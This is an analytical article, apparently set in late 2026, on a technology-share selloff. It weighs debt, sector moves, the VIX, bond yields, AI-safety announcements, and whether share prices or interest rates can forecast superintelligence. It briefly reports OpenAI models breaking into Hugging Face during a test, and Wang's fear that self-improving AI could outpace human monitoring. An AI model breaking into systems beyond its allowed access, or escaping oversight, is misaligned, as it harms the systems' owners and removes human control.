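Debt makes a company's shares fall further when the business loses value. If a business worth $100 billion owes $50 billion, a 10% fall in its value takes 20% off its shares. CoreWeave, which borrowed heavily to buy the chips it rents out, fell 12.0%, slightly less than Nvidia, which has more cash than debt. This is only one company on one day, and shares like CoreWeave's had already fallen after Huang's departure. CoreWeave also earns rent from existing contracts, while chipmakers depend on new orders, so a slowdown would hurt chipmakers first. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that fear about debt drove Friday's selling.

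The biggest buyers of chips lost less than their suppliers. Meta fell more than 5% on Friday and Amazon more than 3%. Over the week Microsoft lost 7.5%, against 22.9% for Nvidia. Either the end of the boom or political limits on construction would produce this gap, since both would reduce suppliers' sales but at least save the buyers money. The gap was larger in the week of the midterms, when technology shares fell but communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, rose 2.3%, according to Der Stieg. In the week of 16 November that sector lost 9.4%. By then investors were selling the companies that pay for data centers nearly as heavily as those companies' suppliers.

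The fall in software shares is surprising because AI agents can replace some of what such companies sell, so the end of the boom should help them, as should limits on data centers. Salesforce fell 9.5% and ServiceNow 6.5% on 17 November, the day's most prominent losses, and Intuit fell 12.8% on the 20th. Intuit had just cut its outlook, which is enough to explain its fall. The falls in Salesforce and ServiceNow fit a general retreat from technology shares better than either of the more specific explanations.

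### Whether money moved into other shares

At 12:59 p.m. on 20 November, Luke Lango, the newsletter editor who had worried about SpaceX's borrowing costs, wrote that "money is leaving tech, not the market". He said that the Dow and the equal-weighted S&P 500 were both up at the time, Lichtenberg reported. Lango was describing a rise in other shares while technology fell. Money can't literally leave one part of the market for another, because every share sold has a buyer.

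An equal-weighted index counts every company the same, whatever its size, so its change is a plain average:

change = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) ÷ n

Nvidia then matters no more than the cereal maker General Mills, and the index shows how a typical company did.

Lango's description was plausible when he wrote it. An hour earlier, the headline of Associated Press' *US stocks waver as tech sell-off continues and Anthropic falls* (2026) still described the market as wavering. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Drops Nearly 4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Market Selloff* (2026) describes an index that was nearly flat early on and then fell steadily through the afternoon. Shortly after 2 p.m., Associated Press' *U.S. stocks tumble, and the S&P 500 drops* (2026) put the S&P 500 10% below its record, or down about 2% on the day. It closed down 3.7%, so nearly half of the loss came in the last two hours. Leveraged funds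 and other rule-based sellers often trade at that time, but the timing alone doesn't show that they were responsible.

The claim no longer held by the close, when 10 of the 11 sectors in the S&P 500 were down. Industrial companies lost 3.1%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks are sharply lower* (2026). A little of the midday pattern remained in consumer staples (food, household goods and the like), which rose 0.7%, and in health care, which was nearly flat.

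Troise and Veiga instead write in their closing report that most stocks outside technology rose, and they cite General Mills, up 3.7%, and the home builder Lennar, up 1%. This is hard to reconcile with a 2.8% fall in the Russell 2000. A few large losers can drag down a sector in which most companies rise, but no company in the Russell 2000 is very large. The sentence may be left over from a version written earlier in the day.

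Lango's argument is stronger over a longer period. In October the equal-weighted S&P 500 rose 4.8% and beat the ordinary index by 5.7 percentage points, its biggest monthly lead since April 2009, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Equal-Weight's Biggest Monthly Edge Over Cap-Weight Since 2009* (2026). The Kobeissi Letter calculated that AI stocks lost more than 13% that month, while the rest of the S&P 500 gained 8% and ended at a record high.

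Doubts about AI itself are the remaining explanation for October. Panic can't explain why most shares rose that month, and Huang's resignation was still two weeks away. Politics could only have mattered if investors were selling ahead of the vote. Doubts about AI don't necessarily mean that the boom is ending, because investors may have decided that AI shares are too expensive even if the data centers go ahead.

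Other shares also held up through the first half of November. In the week of Huang's resignation, the S&P 500 gained 2.5% and the rise spread to more companies even as Nvidia plunged, according to *Grounded* (Duru, 2026). But the next week the equal-weighted index fell 6.6%, about three quarters as much as the ordinary one, so the typical company did badly whether or not it had anything to do with AI.

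### Asian shares

Japan's and South Korea's main indexes each fell more than 5% on Friday 20 November, and Taiwan's fell 5.65%. Taiwan's index had its worst week since October 1997, during the Asian financial crisis. All three markets closed before New York opened, so investors there could react only to Thursday's US losses and the overnight news.

This is weak evidence against political and Nvidia-specific causes, because those causes would also hurt the foreign companies in the comparison. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips, and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix sell memory to the same American data-center builders. If Texas or Ohio stops approving data centers, these companies lose orders too. A fair test would need companies that supply data centers outside the United States for non-American customers, but no major index isolates them.

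Emerging-market shares had fallen 20% from their record by then. Taiwan and South Korea make up a large part of the usual emerging-market indexes, so the drop partly reflects the falls in those two markets and doesn't by itself show that the trouble had spread well beyond AI.

South Korea's index fell another 3.3% on Monday 23 November, before the news of Huang's return, according to the Associated Press. US futures were already rising by then, so the selling did not stop everywhere at once.

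### Government and corporate bonds

The ten-year Treasury yield fell by 0.11 percentage points on 20 November. A bond's price rises when its yield falls, by roughly its duration (a measure of how long investors wait for their money) times the change:

price change ≈ −7.8 × −0.11% = +0.9%

An investor in ten-year Treasuries therefore made almost 1% on a day when the S&P 500 lost 3.7%. All three explanations allow for this gain, but it shows that investors weren't desperate for cash. In the worst days of March 2020, they sold even Treasuries to raise cash, and yields jumped.

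Corporate bonds are more informative. SpaceX's bonds yielded 8.3%, compared with roughly 6% for the average investment-grade company, which paid only about one percentage point more than the US government. In the 2008 financial crisis, the gap between company and government yields rose above six points. Lenders wanted extra interest from an AI borrower and very little from companies in general, which fits doubts about AI and counts against a general panic. But these yields date from the day before the worst of the fall, and they can't show whether AI companies' yields will stay high, as the ending-boom explanation predicts.

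### The VIX

The VIX is the figure that reports most often use for fear in the stock market. The exchange company Cboe calculates it from the prices of options on the S&P 500 that expire in about 30 days. Options cost more when traders expect larger moves. Leaving out a small correction, the formula is:

VIX = 100 × √[(2 ÷ T) × eʳᵀ × Σ (ΔK ÷ K²) × Q(K)]

T is the time to expiry in years and r is the interest rate. Each option lets its owner trade the index at a set level K, ΔK is the gap between neighboring levels, and Q(K) is the option's price. The sum uses puts with K below the current level of the index and calls with K above it. Dividing by K² gives extra weight to puts with a low K, which insure against a deep fall.

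The result is a yearly percentage. Multiplying by the square root of 30/365 turns it into a typical move over the next 30 days:

| Close | VIX | Typical 30-day move in the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Nov | about 16.6 | 4.8% |
| 5 Nov | 26.9 | 7.7% |
| 20 Nov | about 36 | 10.3% |
| 23 Nov | 26.6 | 7.6% |

If returns followed a bell curve, the index would stay within that range about two thirds of the time. The VIX is usually somewhat higher than the volatility that follows, because sellers of insurance want to be paid for the risk.

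A VIX of 36 is almost no help in deciding which explanation is right, because traders expect large moves after any large fall, whatever caused it. The VIX fell 26% on Monday, which looks like the end of a panic, but Huang's return had also just removed one source of uncertainty. The VIX was still 60% higher than on the evening before the post-election selloff.

### Which losses reversed

A share that falls 13.8% has to rise 16% to get back to where it was, because it starts from a lower price. Allowing for this, the chip companies recovered very unevenly on Monday 23 November, going by the gains that Xinhua reported:

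| | 20 Nov | 23 Nov | Part of Friday's loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −13.8% | +31.5% | 197% |
| CoreWeave | −12.0% | +22.3% | 163% |
| Micron | −13.9% | about +19% | about 118% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −10.7% | +14% | about 117% |
| AMD | −13.3% | +6.9% | 45% |

CoreWeave rents out Nvidia's chips and Micron makes memory for them, so both benefit if Nvidia does well, while AMD competes with it. The ranking of Monday's gains is therefore roughly what one would expect if Huang's return was the main news for chip stocks. The Nvidia explanation fits Friday's losses much less well, because AMD fell as far as Nvidia that day.

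Nvidia can't account for all of Monday's rise. On the Nasdaq exchange, 4,088 shares rose and 1,035 fell, according to The Straits Times, and most of those companies have no connection to Nvidia. A rise that broad suggests relief after a week of indiscriminate selling.

Over the next two days the Nasdaq lost 2.1% and the Dow gained 1.2%, a pattern Lango had described too early. By the close on Wednesday 25 November, the Russell 2000 had regained 59% of its loss from the week of 16 November, the Dow 48% and the Nasdaq 38%, based on ABC News's figures. Small companies had recovered faster than AI stocks, even though AI had supposedly driven Monday's rally.

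On Friday 27 November four out of five companies in the S&P 500 rose, KSL reported. *Jensen’s Return to NVIDIA Interrupts a Fearful Market’s Bearish Descent* (Duru, 2026) found that by then at least half the shares in every sector except technology, energy and basic materials were above their average price of the past 50 trading days. The typical company's fall therefore resembled a panic, in that much of it had reversed within a week. Treasury yields were slower to rebound. The ten-year yield was 4.94% that evening, still well below its level of 19 November, though cheaper oil may have helped keep it low.

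In the week to 4 December the S&P 500 was flat, but the equal-weighted index gained 0.8% and technology shares lost 1.2%, according to Der Stieg. Nvidia fell 7.8% and Microsoft 8.7%. Without those two companies' losses, the S&P 500 would have gained 0.9%.

Micron gained 12.4% that week, AMD 6.3% and Broadcom 1.6%, even after Friday's selloff in AI stocks. If investors had been losing confidence in demand for AI chips, all three should have fallen with Nvidia. Nvidia was facing congressional hearings, and its fall that week looks mostly specific to the company.

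Microsoft's shares fell more than they had in the week of 16 November, although it had the strongest cash flow of the four big builders. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and rents computing power to it, and reports of weak OpenAI revenue appeared at the end of the week. Investors seem to have moved from selling nearly everything to selling the companies with the most to lose if AI developers can't pay their bills.

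## Alexandr Wang's warning and its connection with the fall

Alexandr Wang's warning came too late to cause the Nasdaq's loss. He posted it on Sunday 22 November, two days after the index had closed below its starting level for the year, and the index rose 6.5% in the next session. Worries about AI safety could have lowered share prices at other times, by slowing AI development or leading to new laws, but only one of five safety announcements and reports between August and the end of November came just before a fall that reporters blamed on it. The Nasdaq had more than recovered a week later.

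### What Wang argued

Wang, who is 29, co-founded the AI data company Scale AI in 2016. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of it in 2025 and hired him as its first chief AI officer, in charge of Meta Superintelligence Labs (Faisal, 2026, *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving*).

Wang wrote his essay, "Superintelligence is Arriving", in response to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician had produced with the company's AI, Claude, and released that Friday. He called the proof "the absolute pinnacle of intellectual accomplishment" and wrote that building an atomic bomb was a "homework problem" by comparison.

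From this he concluded that AI models will be "intelligent enough to automate all of AI research" (Lichtenberg, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, 2026). He sees "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" as the remaining obstacles. He also pointed to two years of progress in coding, cyber capabilities and AI agents (The New Indian Express, *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control*, 2026). Sunil's *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (2026) reports that Wang expects models to become "clearly superhuman" at improving themselves and considers the scientific and technical problems of making AI more capable "likely solved".

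Experimentation could be a bigger obstacle than Wang's list makes it sound. If AI speeds up a fraction f of research work by a factor of s, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

If AI does the thinking 100 times faster, but half of a project's time originally went to waiting for experiments, the project goes only about twice as fast. If waiting took a tenth of the time, the project goes about nine times as fast. A better researcher may also need fewer experiments, so these figures probably understate the gain. Still, AI could automate all of AI research, as Wang expects, without making it enormously faster.

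Wang fears that people could lose control of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces its more capable successors. He finds it "hard to imagine" that people could keep control if this process were "fully unconstrained", or if AI were "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". According to Kanchwala in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, Wang also thinks superintelligence could advance research faster than people can understand or monitor it. If each model designs the next one, people have to find any fault in a model before it starts on its successor, and they have less time to look as the research speeds up.

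That is an argument for constraining the process, and Wang doesn't conclude that people are bound to lose control. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote. He accused the industry of "lazy thinking" for treating superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only open problem. This fits awkwardly with his title, but he probably means that superintelligence is now technically within reach and people can still decide what to build and how much power to give it.

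Wang asked AI companies to treat safety, alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) and security as "extremely urgent" and to take "meaningfully different actions from the 'default path'", but he did not call for a halt.

### Reactions and Wang's reply

Lichtenberg reports that The Next Web counted more than 8 million views of the post in its first half day. Jon Favreau, once President Obama's chief speechwriter, called it "f—ing madness" and said elected officials should do everything they can to stop AI companies from handing control to machines. Megyn Kelly, a conservative commentator, asked how many more such warnings it would take to get an "all-hands-on-deck reaction".

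Some members of Congress used the post to argue for laws they already wanted. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and Senator Cory Booker urged Congress to "rein in the race to recursive self-improvement". Ansari co-sponsors the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Faisal describes its terms:

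- It would freeze the training, fine-tuning and release of models built with at least 10²⁵ operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and has written safety rules.
- It would ban superintelligence permanently, with up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations.

By most estimates GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, already passed that threshold, so the freeze would affect every leading AI company. Neither the House nor the Senate version has cleared committee.

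Wang replied to Favreau that his warning was not unique. "What I am saying is this path is not inevitable," he wrote. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model by months over safety concerns. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that he also said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants every AI company to use "the vast majority" of its computing power for serving customers rather than for recursive self-improvement.

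An obvious objection to Wang's warning is that Meta is itself spending heavily on the technology. Since January it has raised the low end of its 2026 spending forecast from $115 billion to $135 billion, and Zuckerberg rejected the slowdown that other AI chiefs called for in September. Wang's critics can now ask him the question Zuckerberg raised in August, when Zuckerberg wrote that he couldn't see why people who expect AI to take most jobs and leave humans largely irrelevant "would rush to build that future".

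Meta's spending doesn't make Wang's warning false, and a company can buy chips to run products people use today. But "the vast majority" is a weak limit for a company of Meta's size. If Meta spent 90% of its roughly $140 billion on serving customers, it would have $14 billion left for self-improving AI, about what it paid for its stake in Scale AI.

### Two headlines and the order of events

Lichtenberg's article has two headlines. The one at the top of the page pairs Wang's warning with an AI bubble that "refuses to pop". The other, in the page's data for search engines and social media, dates the warning to "the same week the Nasdaq wiped out its entire 2026 gain". A shorter version of the second headline describes the loss of that gain in the present tense.

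*Fortune* published the article at 4:35 p.m. on Monday 23 November. The market had closed 35 minutes earlier with the Nasdaq 3.6% above its starting level for the year, so the short version was already out of date. Perhaps an editor wrote it before Monday's rally and nobody changed it. None of the headlines says that Wang caused the fall, though a reader who sees only the one about the lost gain might think so. Lichtenberg notes that Wang wasn't writing about Anthropic's share sale or Jensen Huang's departure from Nvidia.

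News can move prices before it is public if investors expect it or somebody leaks it. That is very unlikely here, because investors would have needed to know on Friday what Wang would write on Sunday about a proof that had only just come out. The proof itself is a slightly more likely cause, since it appeared on the day of the fall. But market reports that day attributed the fall to Nvidia's troubles and doubts about the AI build-out, and Asian shares had dropped sharply before New York opened.

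Monday's rise doesn't rule out an effect from the warning. Huang returned to Nvidia that morning, and if his return and the day's other good news added 7.5%, the warning could have subtracted 1% without anyone noticing.

South Korea's market opened on Monday before the news about Huang, and its main index fell 3.3%. The New Indian Express had a report on Wang's essay online about half an hour after trading started in Seoul, so investors there could have reacted to it. But they had a much better reason to sell, because American chip stocks had lost 10.7% after Seoul closed on Friday, and Monday was the first chance to trade on that news in Seoul.

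### How safety concerns could lower share prices

Slower development could delay sales of chips and AI services. The earlier calculation for a one-year delay to every chip sale also works for shorter delays. At the same required return of 10%, a delay of t years costs chipmakers this fraction of their value:

loss = 1 − 1 ÷ 1.10ᵗ

| Delay to all sales | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.4% |
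| Six weeks | 1.1% |
| One year | 9.1% |

A pause at one company hurts the industry far less than this, because its rivals keep buying and may even gain, and the company that pauses can use its chips to serve customers.

New laws could do more damage. When investors come to think a harmful law is more likely, share prices should fall by roughly:

fall = rise in the law's probability × loss if it passes

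Suppose Sanders's bill would take 40% off the value of AI companies. If investors raised their estimate of its chances of becoming law from 5% to 6%, AI shares should fall about 0.4%. For shares to fall 5% in one day, that estimate would have to jump from 5% to about 17%. Such a jump is hard to imagine while President Trump can veto the bill. In September he called the fear of AI taking over "a hoax", according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

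The fall on 5 November, after the midterms, is some evidence that the prospect of new limits can move prices a lot. But investors that day were worried about limits on building data centers, and voters and politicians can want those limits for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

A slower pace might also help cloud companies and other AI companies that already own many chips, though it would hurt the companies that sell them. The return on this year's building depends heavily on how long the chips keep bringing in revenue, and chips lose value more slowly if better ones arrive later.

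### Share prices after pauses and warnings

Investors had a much clearer reason in September than in November to expect slower AI development. On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed independent monitoring of models during development, and both industry-wide and global regulation. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

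On Monday 14 September the Nasdaq fell 147 points, or 0.56%, to 26,186.41. The drop was about 3% of what the index later lost between its October record and 20 November. By 21 September it had set a new record, 3.0% above its level before Amodei's essay.

AI stocks fell much further than the index on 14 September. Nvidia lost 3.3%, AMD 4% and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML 6%. SoftBank, one of the largest investors in OpenAI, lost 10% in Japan according to *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (Sunil, 2026) and 13% according to The News International. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also confirmed that the company was postponing its share sale to 2027, which was bad news for SoftBank regardless of the pace of research.

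In the S&P 500, technology shares fell 1.67%, while communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, rose 2.79%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). This is roughly what we would expect if a slowdown hurts the companies that sell chips and saves money for those that buy them. This divergence is the best evidence that safety news affected share prices at all in these months.

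Even so, it is hard to tell how much of the day's fall the essay caused. Oil prices rose after Saudi Arabia shut a pipeline, the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds climbed to 5.38%, and traders put the chance of a rate increase that Wednesday at 88%.

The market reacted less strongly to OpenAI's August pause. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had stopped some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, the company was responding to a July incident in which its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and to signs that a coming model might have dangerous cyber abilities.

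*Time* published the news in Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) at 2:23 p.m. in New York, 97 minutes before the market closed. The Nasdaq lost 1.6% over that Monday and Tuesday, and some of the loss may have come after the report. But the S&P 500 had been falling since the Friday before. On Wednesday, the first full session after the news, the Nasdaq rose 0.2%. The Associated Press credited the rise to strong company profits and a Treasury move to ease pressure in the bond market, in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 8/19/2026* (2026).

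On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests. The Nasdaq set records on 5 and 6 October. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Shares rose that day and were higher still by Thursday.

| News | Period | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training (18 Aug) | 18 to 19 Aug | +0.2% |
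| AI chiefs call for a slower pace (12 Sept) | 11 to 14 Sept | −0.6% |
| The same | 11 to 21 Sept | +3.0% |
| OpenAI shelves a model (28 Sept) | 21 Sept to 5 Oct | +1.3% |
| Wang's warning (22 Nov) | 20 to 23 Nov | +6.5% |
| Anthropic delays training (30 Nov) | 27 Nov to 3 Dec | +2.7% |

### Why these moves prove little

The table does not show that safety news raises share prices, because the periods differ in length and the one for the shelved model starts a week before the news. The results also change a lot with the dates. If the last row ended one day later, on 4 December, the gain would be 0.2%, because AI stocks fell that day on reports of weak revenue at OpenAI.

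Large daily swings also hide small effects. The VIX closed at 26.6 on 23 November, which means traders expected the S&P 500 to move about 1.7% on a typical day. An effect generally has to be about twice the typical move, or 3.3% here, to be distinguishable from chance. Even if the whole industry had delayed its purchases by six weeks, chipmakers' expected loss would have been only a third of that.

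Averaging over many announcements reduces the noise. The number needed to detect an effect is roughly:

number of announcements = (1.96 × typical daily move ÷ effect)²

If safety news lowers share prices by 0.5% on average, detecting the effect would take about 45 announcements at November's volatility, or about 17 in the calmer market before the midterms, when the typical daily move was 1.05%. The table has five, and at least two coincided with other big news.

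Market reporters have to give a reason for each day's move, and they tend to choose one that fits its direction. They blamed the September essay when shares fell after it, but credited the Treasury and company profits when shares rose the day after OpenAI's pause. Anyone who collects examples from market reports will therefore find safety news mostly on days when shares fell, even if that news doesn't affect prices.

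## Whether share prices can show that superintelligence is near

The sale of AI companies' shares would suggest that Wang was wrong, as *Fortune*'s headline implies, only if investors can see superintelligence coming and expect shareholders to profit from it. In that case, they should expect AI companies to earn enormous profits soon and shouldn't be selling.

### A breakthrough on the day of the fall

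On Friday 20 November, the day the Nasdaq turned negative for the year, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof that prompted Wang's essay. It settles the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled it, two tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

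Anthropic's shares fell that day, cutting its market value by roughly $140 billion. A company's shares can therefore fall even when its AI reaches a historic milestone. The proof itself earns almost nothing, since the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for it, and Lichtenberg notes that the prize stays unclaimed until mathematicians have read the proof. Investors would have bought Anthropic shares only because of what the proof suggested about Claude's future work.

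Friday's prices don't show what investors thought of the proof, because the certification came after the market had closed for the weekend. By Monday, investors were reacting to Huang's return to Nvidia.

### What a share price measures

In theory, a share is worth everything its owner can expect to receive from the company, with later payments counting for less:

price = Σ expected payoutₜ ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

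Here t is the number of years until a payout and r is the yearly return that investors require. The capabilities of the company's AI affect the price only through the payouts and r.

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish consider it "simply futile" to infer AI timelines from share prices. In *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, they point out that shares would be worthless if AI killed everyone. Even if AI went well, a government might nationalize the company that built it. Competition could also force companies with equally capable models to cut prices, so that most of the benefit would go to their customers.

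They also argued that investors couldn't buy shares in the private companies most likely to build such AI. That objection is weaker now that Anthropic is public, but OpenAI is still private.

A made-up example shows how much depends on who gets the profits. Suppose an AI company's share is worth $100 if superintelligence doesn't arrive. If it does arrive, there are three possible outcomes:

- a 20% chance that shareholders keep the profits, and the share is worth $250
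- a 60% chance that competition or taxes take most of them, and it is worth $60
- a 20% chance of catastrophe, and it is worth nothing

The share's expected value with superintelligence is then $86. An investor who raises the chance of superintelligence from 20% to 50% should lower their valuation of the share from $97.20 to $93. If the chance that shareholders keep the profits is 30% instead, and the chance of competition or taxes is 50%, the same investor should raise their valuation from $101 to $102.50. In both cases the investor has become much more convinced that superintelligence is coming, but their valuation changes by less than the Nasdaq did on 20 November.

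Faster growth can also lower share prices through the required return. Take a company that will pay $4 a share next year and increase that by 5% a year, and suppose investors require a return of 9%. The growth formula used earlier for interest rates gives a price of 4 ÷ (0.09 − 0.05) = $100. If AI raises growth to 6%, the price depends on what happens to the required return:

| Required return | Price |
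|---|---|
| Stays at 9% | $133 |
| Rises to 10% | $100 |
| Rises to 11% | $80 |

A commenter on Chow and colleagues' post suggested reducing this problem by comparing AI stocks with other stocks, since a higher required return lowers the prices of both. In October, AI stocks fell while most other shares rose, which interest rates can't easily explain. Investors had probably become less optimistic about AI companies' profits.

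Investors did not necessarily become less optimistic about AI itself. If AI became very capable and very cheap, the companies that sell it would earn less than investors had hoped, and the companies that use it would earn more. October's prices are as consistent with investors expecting this as with disappointment in the technology.

### Why interest rates might be a better guide

Chow and his coauthors prefer to look at real interest rates, meaning interest rates minus expected inflation. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), they argue that people have less reason to save today if they expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract savings. Shares might rise in one case and fall in the other, but real interest rates should rise in both.

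The formula is:

real rate = impatience + yearly risk of death + (1 ÷ σ) × expected growth in consumption

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, regardless of how rich they expect to be. σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. If impatience and the risk of death add up to 1% a year and σ is 1, consumption growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%. Growth of 30%, the paper's threshold for transformative AI, gives a real interest rate of 31%.

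Investors are never certain, so a more realistic calculation gives each outcome a probability. Suppose growth of 30% a year might begin seven years from now. If it does, a ten-year bond covers seven years at 2% and three at 31%, or 107% in total, compared with 20% if it doesn't. The bond's price today is the average of its values in the two cases. With a 10% chance of the boom:

- price = 0.9 × e^(−0.20) + 0.1 × e^(−1.07) = 0.771
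- yield = −ln(0.771) ÷ 10 = 2.6% a year

The same method works for a chance of extinction within the ten years, which would make the bond worthless:

| Chance that investors give it | Ten-year real yield, growth boom | Ten-year real yield, extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 5.4% | 8.9% |

Real yields should be very high if most investors expect transformative AI within a decade. If they think it has a 10% chance, the effect is small enough to be hard to distinguish from other changes in interest rates.

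When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in 2023, real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) also used interest rates and asset prices to argue that investors did not expect such AI soon.

Real interest rates have tended to rise with expected growth, but the link is weak. In Chow and colleagues' comparisons across countries, real rates rose by about half a percentage point, on average, for each extra point of expected growth. Changes in expected growth explained only 1% to 10% of the changes in rates. All of this evidence comes from ordinary growth rates, so applying it to growth of 30% a year is a large extrapolation.

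The value of σ is also in dispute. One estimate, from people's mortgage choices, is 0.1. Each extra point of growth would then add ten points to the real rate, and the $100 share in the earlier example would fall to about $31. Higher growth lowers share prices in this way when σ is below one. (The paper states the rule the other way round in one sentence, but its formula and its own example agree with this version.)

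### Whether investors would price it in

If AI makes the future more uncertain, people might not save less. A worker who thinks AI could either make her rich or take her job may save more in case she loses it. When growth is uncertain, the formula for the real rate subtracts the variance of growth divided by 2σ². If σ is 1 and the standard deviation of growth is 20 percentage points, this lowers the real rate by two percentage points.

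Growth may also reduce the value of extra money less than the formula assumes. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". Another dollar soon matters less to people if growth only gives them more of what they already have, but they may want to save as much as before if AI keeps creating new things worth buying, such as cures for diseases. Chow and his coauthors accept that new goods could break the link between interest rates and growth, but not the link between interest rates and the risk of extinction.

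Another objection is that traders have no financial reason to estimate the risk of extinction accurately. They couldn't collect on a correct bet that it will happen, and a commenter on the post about share prices argued that professional traders earn money by picking shares that rise, while no client pays them to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

But a trader can profit before superintelligence arrives if other investors come to expect it. If the yield on a 20-year bond that pays everything at the end rises from 2% to 5%, its price falls by 44%, and anyone who had bet against it makes a large gain. A trader who is right about superintelligence five years before other investors agree may still run out of money or clients while waiting.

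Investors can also be slow to understand what is coming. The S&P 500 set a record on 19 February 2020, when COVID-19 was already spreading in several countries, and lost about a third of its value over the next five weeks. The gap between the expectations of AI developers and bond investors may be another example. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin discussed why interest rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

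### Bond yields around AI releases

If investors take transformative AI seriously, bond yields should move when investors learn about its progress. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tested whether yields moved around the release dates of major AI models. The first version covered 15 releases from five developers. A July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

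Yields fell, although Chow and his coauthors' argument suggests they would rise if the releases were good news about AI. The average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and it lasted about six weeks. To see how often chance would produce such a result, Andrews and Farboodi also measured yields around 5,000 sets of random dates. After a correction for testing many bonds, the probability was about 4% over 15 trading days on either side of a release. Over 30 days it was 13%, above the usual 5% cutoff for ruling out chance.

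They then sorted the releases by how the typical forecast for the arrival of general AI changed on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases, and yields fell clearly. It moved later around the other 13, and yields showed no clear change. This makes coincidence a less likely explanation, although the result loses statistical significance without certain pairs or trios of releases.

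Andrews and Farboodi also found no clear response to the releases in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares. That is direct evidence against using share prices to track AI progress, but it doesn't show that investors ignored the releases. If Nvidia's shares typically move 3% a day, they typically move about 23% over 60 trading days. Even the average of 30 separate 60-day periods would have to differ from normal by about 8% to stand out. The periods studied overlap, which makes an effect even harder to detect.

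In October 2025 Andrews and Farboodi took the fall in yields as a sign that investors were "unconvinced that AI will generate sustained or widespread growth". That is hard to believe because the implied drop in expected growth is so large. In their simple model, each AI release lowers expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, which adds up to 1.47 points across all 30 releases. US consumption per person has grown by only about 2% a year over the long run, so improvements in AI would have to have made investors stop expecting most of that growth.

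The 2026 revision is more cautious and discusses explanations in which yields fall even though investors expect AI to succeed:

- Ricardo Caballero argues that AI makes wealthy people richer, and that they save much of the gain, partly in bonds.
- Caleb Maresca argues that the people whose demand sets bond prices may not own AI shares and may expect AI to lower their wages, so they save more.
- Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue that faster growth would bring in more tax revenue and make US government debt safer.

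The last of these has some evidence against it, because the price of insurance against a US default barely moved around the releases. The other two are harder to test. Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their developers can run, and rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. Investors may therefore care about who will profit from AI as well as how capable it is.

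A 30-day window also includes a lot of unrelated news. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, instead used three-day windows around 26 AI release dates. They studied the natural rate of interest, the real rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. It has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but in those windows it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, depending on how they estimated it. Only one of their four estimates is statistically significant at the 5% level.

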